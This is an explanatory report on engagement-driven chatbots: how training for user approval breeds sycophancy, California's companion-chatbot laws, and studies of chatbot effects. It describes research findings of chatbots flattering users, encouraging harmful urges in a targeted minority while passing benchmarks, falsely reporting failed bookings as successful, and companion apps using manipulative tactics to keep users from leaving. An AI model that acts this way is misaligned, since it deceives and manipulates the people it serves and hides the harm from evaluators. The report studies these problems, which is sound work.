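# Guardrails for conversational AI: what rules could society impose on chatbots that testing cannot prove safe?

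## What is an engagement-driven chatbot, and when is it misaligned?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. OpenAI popularized chatbots with ChatGPT in late 2022, and Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude are similar. People use these programs to look things up, write code and draft letters. Some also use them for company, which is the main purpose of other apps such as Replika and Character.AI.

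An engagement-driven chatbot is a conversational AI product whose training, design or business model rewards user approval, longer conversations or repeat visits. The term describes an incentive and has no legal force. It applies in degrees, since almost every company that offers a chatbot to the public wants people to enjoy it and return. That isn't sinister in itself, since people also return to good doctors. Problems start when the answer that pleases a user differs from the one that serves them. Lawmakers in California, New York and elsewhere have begun to write rules for that case. How well such rules can work depends in part on how the product is built and which company builds each part.

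### How companies build a chatbot

A current chatbot is built around a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and puts out text. The network is a very large set of adjustable numerical connections. Its training begins with a stage developers call pre-training. They cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words), show the network an unfinished sequence and have it predict the next token, as California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in *SB 1119* (2026), its analysis of a bill on children and chatbots. When the prediction is wrong, the training software adjusts the connections to improve later predictions. GPT-4, the model behind an earlier ChatGPT, was reportedly trained this way on some 10 trillion words, most of them from the public internet. After pre-training, a model can continue almost any text in a fitting style, but it has no settled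 habit of answering questions, let alone of answering them kindly.

Post-training shapes how a chatbot responds to users. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods. Developers may train the model further on examples of the responses they want. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. For mathematics and code, a program can often check whether an answer is right and set the reward accordingly. Most conversation has no such check, so developers rely on human feedback, in which people judge the model's responses and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. A question such as whether to forgive a brother has no answer key, so training has to rely on people's approval instead. This reliance on approval gives rise to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with, praise or validate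 a user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

A company turns a trained model into a product by adding other software. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. The company writes hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user normally never sees. These may give the chatbot a name, a manner and a list of subjects to avoid. Memory stores details from earlier conversations and feeds them back to the model in later ones, so the chatbot can ask on Thursday how Monday's interview went. Notifications bring the user back to the app. Safety filters, often separate programs, screen messages to and from the model, and may block a message or show a crisis hotline number instead.

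A company can change any of these parts without retraining the model. Developers also often keep training the model after release, so a chatbot may behave differently in June than it did in March, even under the same name.

### Developers and operators

A model's developer is the company that trains it. A chatbot's operator is the person or company that makes it available to users, whether or not they built the underlying model. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, but other chatbots have a separate developer and operator. A small firm may pay to send its users' messages to another company's model and show the replies under its own brand, or it may download a model whose developer has published the weights (the strengths of the connections in its neural network) and train it further.

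| Layer | What it settles | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Fluency and general knowledge | Developer |
| Post-training | General manner, including how readily the model agrees or refuses | Developer, and any operator that trains the model further |
| Hidden instructions | Persona, tone and permitted subjects | Operator |
| Memory and notifications | Whether a conversation carries on over weeks, and whether the app calls the user back | Operator |
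| Safety filters | Which messages the system blocks or answers with a referral | Operator, sometimes the developer too |

A rule has to apply to whoever controls the part of the system it regulates. For example, only the operator can obey a ban on late-night notifications. Excessive agreeableness is harder to trace to one party, because it may come from the developer's post-training, the operator's instructions or both. An operator that rents its model can write instructions against flattery, add a filter or switch supplier, but it cannot retrain the model. The developer can retrain it and so improve every app that runs on it, but may not know that one of those apps uses it to play a jealous girlfriend.

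SB 243, California's first companion chatbot law, has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its duties fall on operators, defined in the Assembly Committee's summary of the statute as anyone who offers people in California a platform for talking to companion chatbots. On its face, that definition leaves out a developer that only supplies a model for someone else's app.

### Companions and assistants

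A companion chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The Assembly Committee names Replika, Character.AI and Nomi as examples. Their makers advertise personas for friendship, romance, mentoring or therapy, and typically let users shape the persona's appearance and personality. The makers of general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini instead offer help with tasks.

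In practice, the uses of the two kinds of chatbot overlap. For *Digital Companionship*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2026) surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, who all spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and interviewed 30 of them. Participants ranked sixteen roles the chatbot might play. As the products' marketing would suggest, "assistant" ranked first for ChatGPT and "friend" first for Replika. But "advisor" came third for ChatGPT and second for Replika, and Replika users gave "assistant" the same average rank as "partner". Some interviewees wrote with Replika's help, and some confided in ChatGPT. The researchers recruited heavy users through a paid survey site and social media groups, so the study shows that the roles overlap, but not how often they do so among the general public.

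OpenAI has encouraged the overlap. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has promoted ChatGPT's ability to "act like a friend", as the Assembly Committee notes. Manoli and colleagues write that when the company withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users complained that it restored the model for a time and began making the successor warmer.

### How many people use chatbots, and for what

OpenAI told the press that ChatGPT alone had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by early December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a DoNews article citing Bloomberg. In February the company had counted 900 million weekly users.

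The most detailed recent surveys of how people use chatbots are American. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February. About half use chatbots, and about a quarter do so every day. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) puts the share of users at 49%, compared with 33% in 2024, though Pew changed its question in between. The most common purpose is looking up information, which 42% of adults use chatbots for (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Ten percent use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five seeks emotional support from them (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

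Elon University's surveys give higher figures than Pew's. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week. Elon asked about language models and Pew asked about chatbots, which may explain part of the gap but probably not all. Pew's lower figure is the more cautious one to use.

Pew's and Elon's figures on companionship roughly agree when they measure the same purpose, though they look just as far apart at first. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), also from Elon, classes 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users". That group includes anyone who had used AI in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, including to amuse or entertain oneself, which 66% of the group had done. Only 20% of the group had turned to AI when lonely, and 32% had used it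 to discuss their feelings. Those shares equal about 5% and 9% of all adult internet users, close to Pew's 4% and 10%. The Elon survey had 1,000 respondents and a margin of error of 3.68 points (Rainie and Husser, 2026). Even 4% of American adults is about ten million people.

The figures for teenagers are older and less settled. The Assembly Committee cites a 2025 report in which roughly half of teens used companion chatbots. *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), from the Future of Privacy Forum, cites a survey in which 72% had ever used one.

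Which chatbots the adults use matters for the law. Of the companion users in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. These figures don't show which chatbot they confided in. Still, 20% turn to AI when they are lonely, and many of them were probably talking to a general-purpose assistant.

### What California counts as a companion chatbot

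A law that covered only products sold as companions would miss those people. SB 243 instead defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do. It must have a natural-language interface, give "adaptive, human-like responses" and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The statute lists two ways of meeting those needs: showing anthropomorphic features (traits that make software seem human) and being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions".

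This test applies regardless of how the company advertises the product or what a given user does with it. An assistant that speaks in the first person, answers sadness with sympathy and recalls last week's conversation arguably meets every element, even when its user only wants a spreadsheet formula. The Assembly Committee reads the category this way and writes that ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots".

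That view comes from a legislative committee, not a court. Soon after the governor signed SB 243, the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, warned that companies might remain unsure which products it covers, particularly general-purpose ones. For instance, it is unclear how many interactions with the same user amount to a sustained relationship. The Forum also found California's definition slightly broader than the one in New York's 2025 law, which refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and start exchanges unprompted.

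SB 243 excludes chatbots used only for customer service or a business's internal work, video-game characters that cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit content, and stand-alone devices such as voice-activated assistants. Neither the Committee nor the Forum lists general-purpose assistants among the exclusions. The exclusions also suggest that the drafters expected the core definition to be broad, since a law that covered only artificial friends would have little need to exempt customer service bots.

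Because the definition is so broad, duties written with lonely or suicidal users in mind also apply to a product that most people use for homework and email. But the breadth also prevents an operator from escaping those duties by calling its companion an assistant. The legislature seems to accept this trade-off, since SB 1119, which the governor signed in September 2026 as Adam's Law, still had the same definition when the Committee analysed it in July.

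### When a chatbot is misaligned

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he plans to quit his job, cash in his pension and open a restaurant, although he has never worked in one. A candid friend would ask hard questions, but the chatbot calls the plan bold and offers to draft his resignation letter. It does this because it learned in training that people respond well to encouragement, not because someone hacked it or the company wanted it to encourage ruinous decisions.

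That is misalignment, meaning behaviour by an AI system that departs from what its users or makers intend, or from users' interests, because of what the system learned and not because of an outside attack. The restaurant case is an example of sycophancy. Other problems can arise in the same conversation and need different remedies.

The chatbot might tell the man that his city requires no food licence when it does. This kind of factual error is called a hallucination, a falsehood that the model states in a confident tone. The Assembly Committee distinguishes this from sycophancy, which tilts the answer towards what the user already believes or wants. The praise for the restaurant may contain no false statements. A tester can check the licence claim against the city's rules, but has to judge the praise against some idea of good advice. The two problems can also occur together, as when a chatbot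 invents a statistic that favours the plan.

Or the man might ask for forged bank statements to show a lender. If the chatbot supplies them, it does what its user wants, but the lender bears the loss. This is deliberate misuse, and the usual defences against it are refusals and filters.

Now suppose that the operator earns more when conversations run long, and gives the chatbot hidden instructions to praise every plan and to raise a new topic whenever the user tries to leave. The man reads the same warm words as before, but the chatbot is now doing what its operator wants at his expense, which is a conflict of interest. Testing by the operator will not fix this, because the operator chooses the standard for the test and this chatbot meets it. Better tests would only confirm that it flatters users reliably. Someone else has to set the standard or remove the operator's incentive to have the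 chatbot flatter users.

Many real cases will be less clear. A company may reward return visits in training and get flattery without ever asking for it. Users cannot tell whether the company intended the flattery. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 35% of companion users said that their chatbot at times agrees with them too much, and 27% that it at times wants to keep them talking, but neither figure shows whether the behaviour came from an accident of training or a business decision. The June 2026 draft of SB 1119 defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing ...". Because the definition includes "effect", a prosecutor would not have to prove intent.

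The remedy still depends on the company's motive. A company that wants its chatbot to stop flattering people needs better methods of training and testing. But if the company learns that flattery brings users back and keeps it for that reason, the misalignment has become a conflict of interest.

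## How does training for approval turn a chatbot against its user's interests?

In the simplest version of the restaurant case, the chatbot learned to praise plans because the people judging its answers slightly preferred praise. A slight preference is enough because training can magnify it.

### How a preference becomes a score

Training on human feedback begins with comparisons. A rater, usually a paid one, reads a user's message with two possible answers and picks the better answer. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes in a message and an answer and puts out one number, the predicted reward. Developers commonly link these numbers to the raters' choices through the Bradley-Terry model, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use in their analysis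 of the problem:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the predicted rewards of answers A and B. If they are equal, the formula gives 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, it gives 73%.

The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers with a high predicted reward. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the model the developer started with, since a chatbot that pursues the score without limit may find odd text that scores well and helps nobody. Training looks for the chatbot π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

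E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average predicted reward for the chatbot's answers, y, to users' messages, x. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the chatbot's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the original model, π₀. The number β sets the training pressure, with a larger β meaning a smaller penalty for moving away from π₀. No term measures truth or the user's welfare, which affect the predicted reward only as far as they influenced the raters.

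### A worked example

Suppose the chatbot can give the man with the restaurant plan either a flattering answer or a candid one, and the original model gives the flattering one 20% of the time. Raters who compare the two prefer the flattering answer 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the flattering answer's predicted reward is then higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.20.

The best solution to the training problem multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In this example, the odds of a flattering answer start at 1 to 4, and each unit of β multiplies them by 55/45.

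| Training pressure (β) | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 20% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 93% |

At the highest training pressure, the chatbot flatters 93% of the time, although 45 in 100 raters wanted the candid answer. Training pushes the chatbot towards whichever answer scores higher, even by a narrow margin, rather than reproducing the split among raters.

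Training for approval can also reduce flattery. By the same arithmetic, if 55 of 100 raters had preferred the candid answer, a β of 10 would have cut the share of flattering answers from 20% to about 3%. The effect depends on which answer raters prefer, which is an empirical question.

To measure how much reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. A model wrote 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The researchers then drew several answers from a chatbot for each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers, agreement with the mistake rose on the prompts where agreeing answers scored higher on average and fell on the others,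 as the theory predicts.

So reward models preferred replies that corrected the user on most of these questions, though the questions had answers a rater could look up. There is no such answer when a user asks whether to open a restaurant, and raters probably have less to weigh against the appeal of a kind reply.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because a supportive answer feels kinder and because some raters share the user's mistake. They conjecture that this preference is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, but they have not tested this. Chatbot users do the same when they click a thumbs-up button.

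They also derive a remedy, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the restaurant example, deducting 0.20 for flattery would keep it at its original 20%. But the developer needs software that reliably recognises undue agreement, including agreement by tone or omission, and a chatbot trained against such a detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

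### From paid raters to users

Companies increasingly collect judgements more cheaply from their own users. In April 2025, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of a GPT-4o update, then withdrew the update within days because it was too sycophantic (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

Meta has published a more detailed account of such training, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples from the Meta AI chatbot to predict whether a user would put a heart on a reply. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. They then trained three versions of a chatbot, giving hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 and keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same.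 They tested all three on live users, with at least a million messages each.

The version with the middle weight received 9.7% more hearts than the version with zero weight, and the version with the highest weight received 28% more. Hearts are rare, so the larger gain only raised them from about 0.10% of replies to 0.13%. On the developers' own measure, helpfulness fell by 4% with the middle weight and 16% with the highest, and safety scores also dropped. The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones.

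The most heavily trained version also began to say goodbye for no reason. Users often leave a heart as they sign off, so training rewarded farewells, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%. Approval and engagement are different targets, so training for approval can make a chatbot more ingratiating while its conversations get shorter.

### Choosing versions by live comparison

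Engagement can shape a chatbot even if training never rewards engagement. Product teams usually run A/B tests, in which they give each of several versions to a random group of users and compare the results. If a team keeps the version with the most return visits or the longest sessions, it selects for whatever produced them, whether better answers or more flattery.

The makers of Chai, a companion app, have been unusually open about optimizing for engagement. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on signs of engagement, such as whether the user wrote back. For each message, the app generated several replies and showed the user only the highest-scoring one. In live tests, conversations grew by up to 70%, and retention, the share of users who come back, rose by more than 30%. The researchers never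 changed the chatbot model itself, so someone who examined only that model would have missed this selection, which took place in separate software. A later paper, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), also compared chatbots by the average time spent per visiting user.

By April 2025, OpenAI's product team was tracking how many users returned each day or week, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). Their New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, four of whom said that in live tests, users were more likely to come back daily when they had the GPT-4o update that the company later withdrew.

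Training a model to succeed with an audience can make it dishonest. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, even when the models were told to stay truthful. These models wrote for a crowd rather than for one person in conversation, so the figures apply only loosely to chatbots.

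### Singling out susceptible users

A chatbot that treats most people well and a few very badly can still look good on average. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how training can produce such a chatbot. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to simulate users, who gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down. They trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version and repeated the cycle.

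In four test situations, simulated users confided a harmful urge to a therapy chatbot, tried to book a ticket through a tool that failed, asked whether to try something risky such as smoking, or raised a political topic. At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour in at least some circumstances. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and violence, reporting failed bookings as successful, leaving out the drawbacks of risky choices and endorsing extreme political views.

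Users who reward bad advice predictably end up with a chatbot that gives it. The more troubling result came when researchers let only a small minority of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. Each user had a short background description, which for this minority hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when the minority was 2% of all users, training produced a chatbot that encouraged their harmful urges and gave everyone else appropriate advice, because treating the two groups differently earned the highest total score. The hints did not have to mention gullibility, as long as something in the text distinguished the groups.

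Standard tests missed this because they did not contain the cues that set off the behaviour. When Williams and colleagues ran public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored no worse than the original model, and models trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original. Adding conventional safety examples to the training improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some situations. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the ticket and began talking users out of the trip.

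All of these users were simulated, which is the main weakness of the work. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared human and simulated users and found that the simulated ones were more sycophantic towards the chatbot and more eager for a relationship from the outset. This suggests that such experiments overstate how readily people reward flattery. But it also found that human users and the model made each other more sycophantic from turn to turn, whereas the model became less sycophantic when a simulated user became more so. Simulations may therefore miss some of the escalation in real conversations. Williams and colleagues argue that their result holds as long as a few real users behave like the simulated minority, which seems a modest assumption.

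### When the chatbot cannot tell users apart

The most direct follow-up, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), studies a chatbot that has no such hints. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to improve the mood of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these validation seekers from zero to 50%, then tested the resulting models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

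The original model cleared 34% of the at-fault posters of blame. Training without validation seekers left that figure almost unchanged, but each 10-point increase in their share raised it by 3 to 4 points. The chatbot could still tell which posters were at fault as well as before, but it cleared both groups more often. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. The share cleared rose by 11 points among at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who didn't ask.

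When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the chatbot instead singled out the validation seekers. It cleared at least 96% of them, guilty or not, and became stricter with other users. This fits the earlier finding of Williams and colleagues. Whether all users get somewhat worse advice or a few get much worse advice seems to depend on what the chatbot can learn about them. Memory features give a chatbot a great deal of information about a user, so they could make the second outcome more likely, though neither experiment tested this directly.

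Scores on standard benchmarks again barely changed. Zhang and colleagues also examined six usable empathetic chatbots that other teams had released. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six chatbots told them they were not at fault more often than the base models did. Those chatbots differ from their base models in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment.

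### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Something similar happens in commercial companion apps when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps with 200 short conversations each, ending every conversation with a goodbye and classifying the chatbot's reply. The replies came from the apps themselves, but GPT-4o wrote most of the users' messages.

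PolyBuzz answered 59% of goodbyes with a manipulative message, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.ai 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average without Flourish. Including Flourish, the rate across all 1,200 goodbyes was 31%.

The researchers then tested five of the six tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each participant chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

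| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Implies that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Presses the user to answer a question | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
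| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

Every tactic kept people chatting longer, but enjoyment was not the reason. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"), while anger led people to reply to all five tactics. Three quarters of a sample of participants who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it does not depend on a long attachment.

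Users may not abandon or criticize a chatbot for using the tactic that works best. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 other people the same replies. Compared with those who read a neutral farewell, people who read that the chatbot had grabbed the user's arm were much more inclined to abandon the app and warn others about it, but people who read the hint were no more inclined to do so. A company that watched only its complaints and cancellations would see little reason to remove the hint.

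The extra time averaged under two minutes, and the study did not follow people over weeks. The audit also cannot establish why the apps behave this way. De Freitas and colleagues point to the apps' business models, which reward time in the app. Flourish's clean record fits that explanation, but Chai's record fits it less well, because Chai had published its methods for prolonging conversations and still had the lowest rate of the other five apps. Several of these apps also host characters created by users, so some of the clingy behavior may come from how users wrote the characters.

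### Do companies optimise for time spent?

OpenAI denies that it tries to keep people talking. "Our goal isn't to hold your attention", the company wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), adding that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But the company wrote in the same post that it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because it sees their return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

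Some of OpenAI's decisions support the denial. In August 2025 it switched the default to GPT-5, a less validating model. It later announced that it would retire the restored GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, although, according to Fortune (2026), about 100,000 people may still have been using it every day.

Other evidence points the other way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Advertising has since strengthened the incentive to keep people using ChatGPT. When OpenAI set out its plans for ads, it promised not to "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", but a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) argued that the promise would be hard to keep and to measure. The column noted that an 8% rise in engagement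 at Meta in the second quarter of 2025 had come with a 22% rise in advertising revenue. By May 2026 OpenAI was planning to extend its advertising trial to Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to the Greek edition of its page on the trial, *Δοκιμές διαφημίσεων στο ChatGPT*.

The promise and the memo do not contradict each other, because a company can disregard time spent and still choose its products by whether users return each day. Return visits are a reasonable sign of usefulness, but they do not show whether a user came back because the advice worked or because the chatbot gave praise. A promise about minutes also offers limited reassurance, since the most ingratiating chatbot in Meta's experiment was the one most inclined to say goodbye.

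Outsiders could learn more from a company's launch records, which would show which metrics it used to choose between candidate versions and whether staff objected, but companies keep those records private. The public knows about OpenAI's choices mostly from the company's own posts and from employees who spoke to reporters.

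## How much harm and how much good do these chatbots do?

Outsiders rarely learn why a company chose one version of its chatbot over another, but they can study what happens to the people who use it. The most reliable method is a randomised trial, in which researchers assign people to different treatments by chance. The groups then start out alike on average, so a difference at the end probably comes from the treatment. But if everyone in a trial talks to a chatbot, researchers cannot tell whether they would have been better off without one.

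### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The best-known trial has that limitation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and collected more than 300,000 messages. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, then compared the groups' loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect.

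Participants who chose to talk for longer had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The researchers did not assign the extra time, so this does not prove that ChatGPT makes people lonely. Lonely people have more reason to keep talking, so loneliness may have led to more chatting, chatting may have led to more loneliness, or both. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) notes in its review of the research that no group went without a chatbot. The trial therefore does not show whether a month of ChatGPT did its participants good or harm.

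The same trial did find a change in whom people want to confide in. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared participants' answers at the start and end of the month. Among those who had discussed personal matters with ChatGPT, the preference for discussing such matters with a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Those who had kept to non-personal topics barely changed. Since the researchers assigned the topics, the conversations probably caused the shift, and they took only about five minutes a day. However, these were reported preferences, and Fang and colleagues found no matching difference in how much time the groups spent with other people.

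### Flattery after a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University tested the effects of flattery. They first gave 11,587 prompts to 11 language models and counted how often the models endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. They found that the models did so 49% more often than humans.

The 49% figure appears to be a gap in percentage points, averaged over requests for everyday advice (48 points), Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong (51) and statements about harmful or dishonest acts (47). On everyday advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models averaged about 87%, whereas a relative increase of 49% would bring the human rate to only 58%. The Decoder, a technology news site, also gives the everyday advice results in points,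 with individual models between 38 and 55 points above the human rate. On the Reddit posts the human rate is zero by design, because the researchers picked only posts with that verdict.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had found them at fault, and read a reply that sided with either them or the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had designed to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

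| Experiment | Willingness to repair the relationship | Belief that one was in the right |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with the reply's tone varied | 28% lower | 62% higher |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply's stated author varied | 21% lower | 43% higher |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 10% lower | 25% higher |

*Effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a non-sycophantic one.*

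This is good evidence that flattery changes how people judge a quarrel, at least for a short time. Both effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, where flattery lowered participants' willingness to repair the relationship by about half a point on a seven-point scale and raised their belief that they were in the right by about one point on another. The researchers did not check whether participants later apologised. In the live conversations, they heard only one side of each quarrel, so some participants who became less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for.

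Telling people that a reply came from an AI did not weaken the effect, so rules that rely on labels may do little to prevent it. A more mechanical tone did not weaken it either. Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

### Trials lasting several weeks

People usually consult a chatbot more than once, so Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Most had 12 conversations about personal problems with one of three versions of GPT-4o, which affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. The rest had no conversations and completed only the first and last surveys.

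By the end, people with the affirming chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a problem to it as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but the two groups did not differ in mood or in time spent with others. The researchers had planned to measure satisfaction but labelled it exploratory, so that finding needs repeating. They chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, where flattery can do the most damage.

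In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. They mostly said it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, and were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. If users could pick their chatbot's manner, many would therefore end up with one that flatters them.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and paid people to stop using AI. They blocked AI assistants in the browsers of 625 regular ChatGPT users, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. Loneliness fell by a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, enough to move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. That group also reported seeing more people, but its mood and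 wider well-being did not improve measurably. The gap in loneliness remained two weeks after the trial, when everyone was free to use AI again.

About 84% of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, so not many can have treated the chatbot they gave up as a friend. Some wrote that they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from it. If that explains the result, even an assistant that doesn't flatter its users can somewhat reduce their contact with other people, because they ask it for help instead.

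The trial has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. In the one-day group, 26% dropped out, compared with 14% in the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the uneven losses and got similar results, but they could only adjust for differences they had measured.

### Evidence of benefit

Other trials have found that chatbots help. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial at several institutions in which some students were asked to use the well-being app Flourish at least twice a week. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, as one would expect when students settle in, but it fell faster among those with the app. They also gained a stronger sense of belonging, while the other group changed little. In the farewell study, Flourish never pressed users to stay, so these results may not carry over to products that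 do.

De Freitas and colleagues, who also ran the farewell study, found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion, by about as much as after talking to another person. The relief recurred over a week of daily use. This is compatible with the trial in which people gave up ChatGPT, because talking to a chatbot may relieve loneliness for an evening and still leave a person with fewer friends to call the next month.

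A trial described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found neither benefit nor harm on average. For 21 days, 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games, and the two groups ended up with similar levels of loneliness and similar relationships. With so few participants, however, the trial would probably have missed an effect as small as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

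Help in a crisis is harder to study, because researchers cannot ethically turn suicidal people away to see how they fare. Most of the evidence comes from users' own accounts. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3%, or about 30 people, said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. It may well have saved some of their lives, since a chatbot answers at three in the morning, when most friends and clinics do not. But a survey like this has no comparison group, and it misses anyone who got worse and deleted the app.

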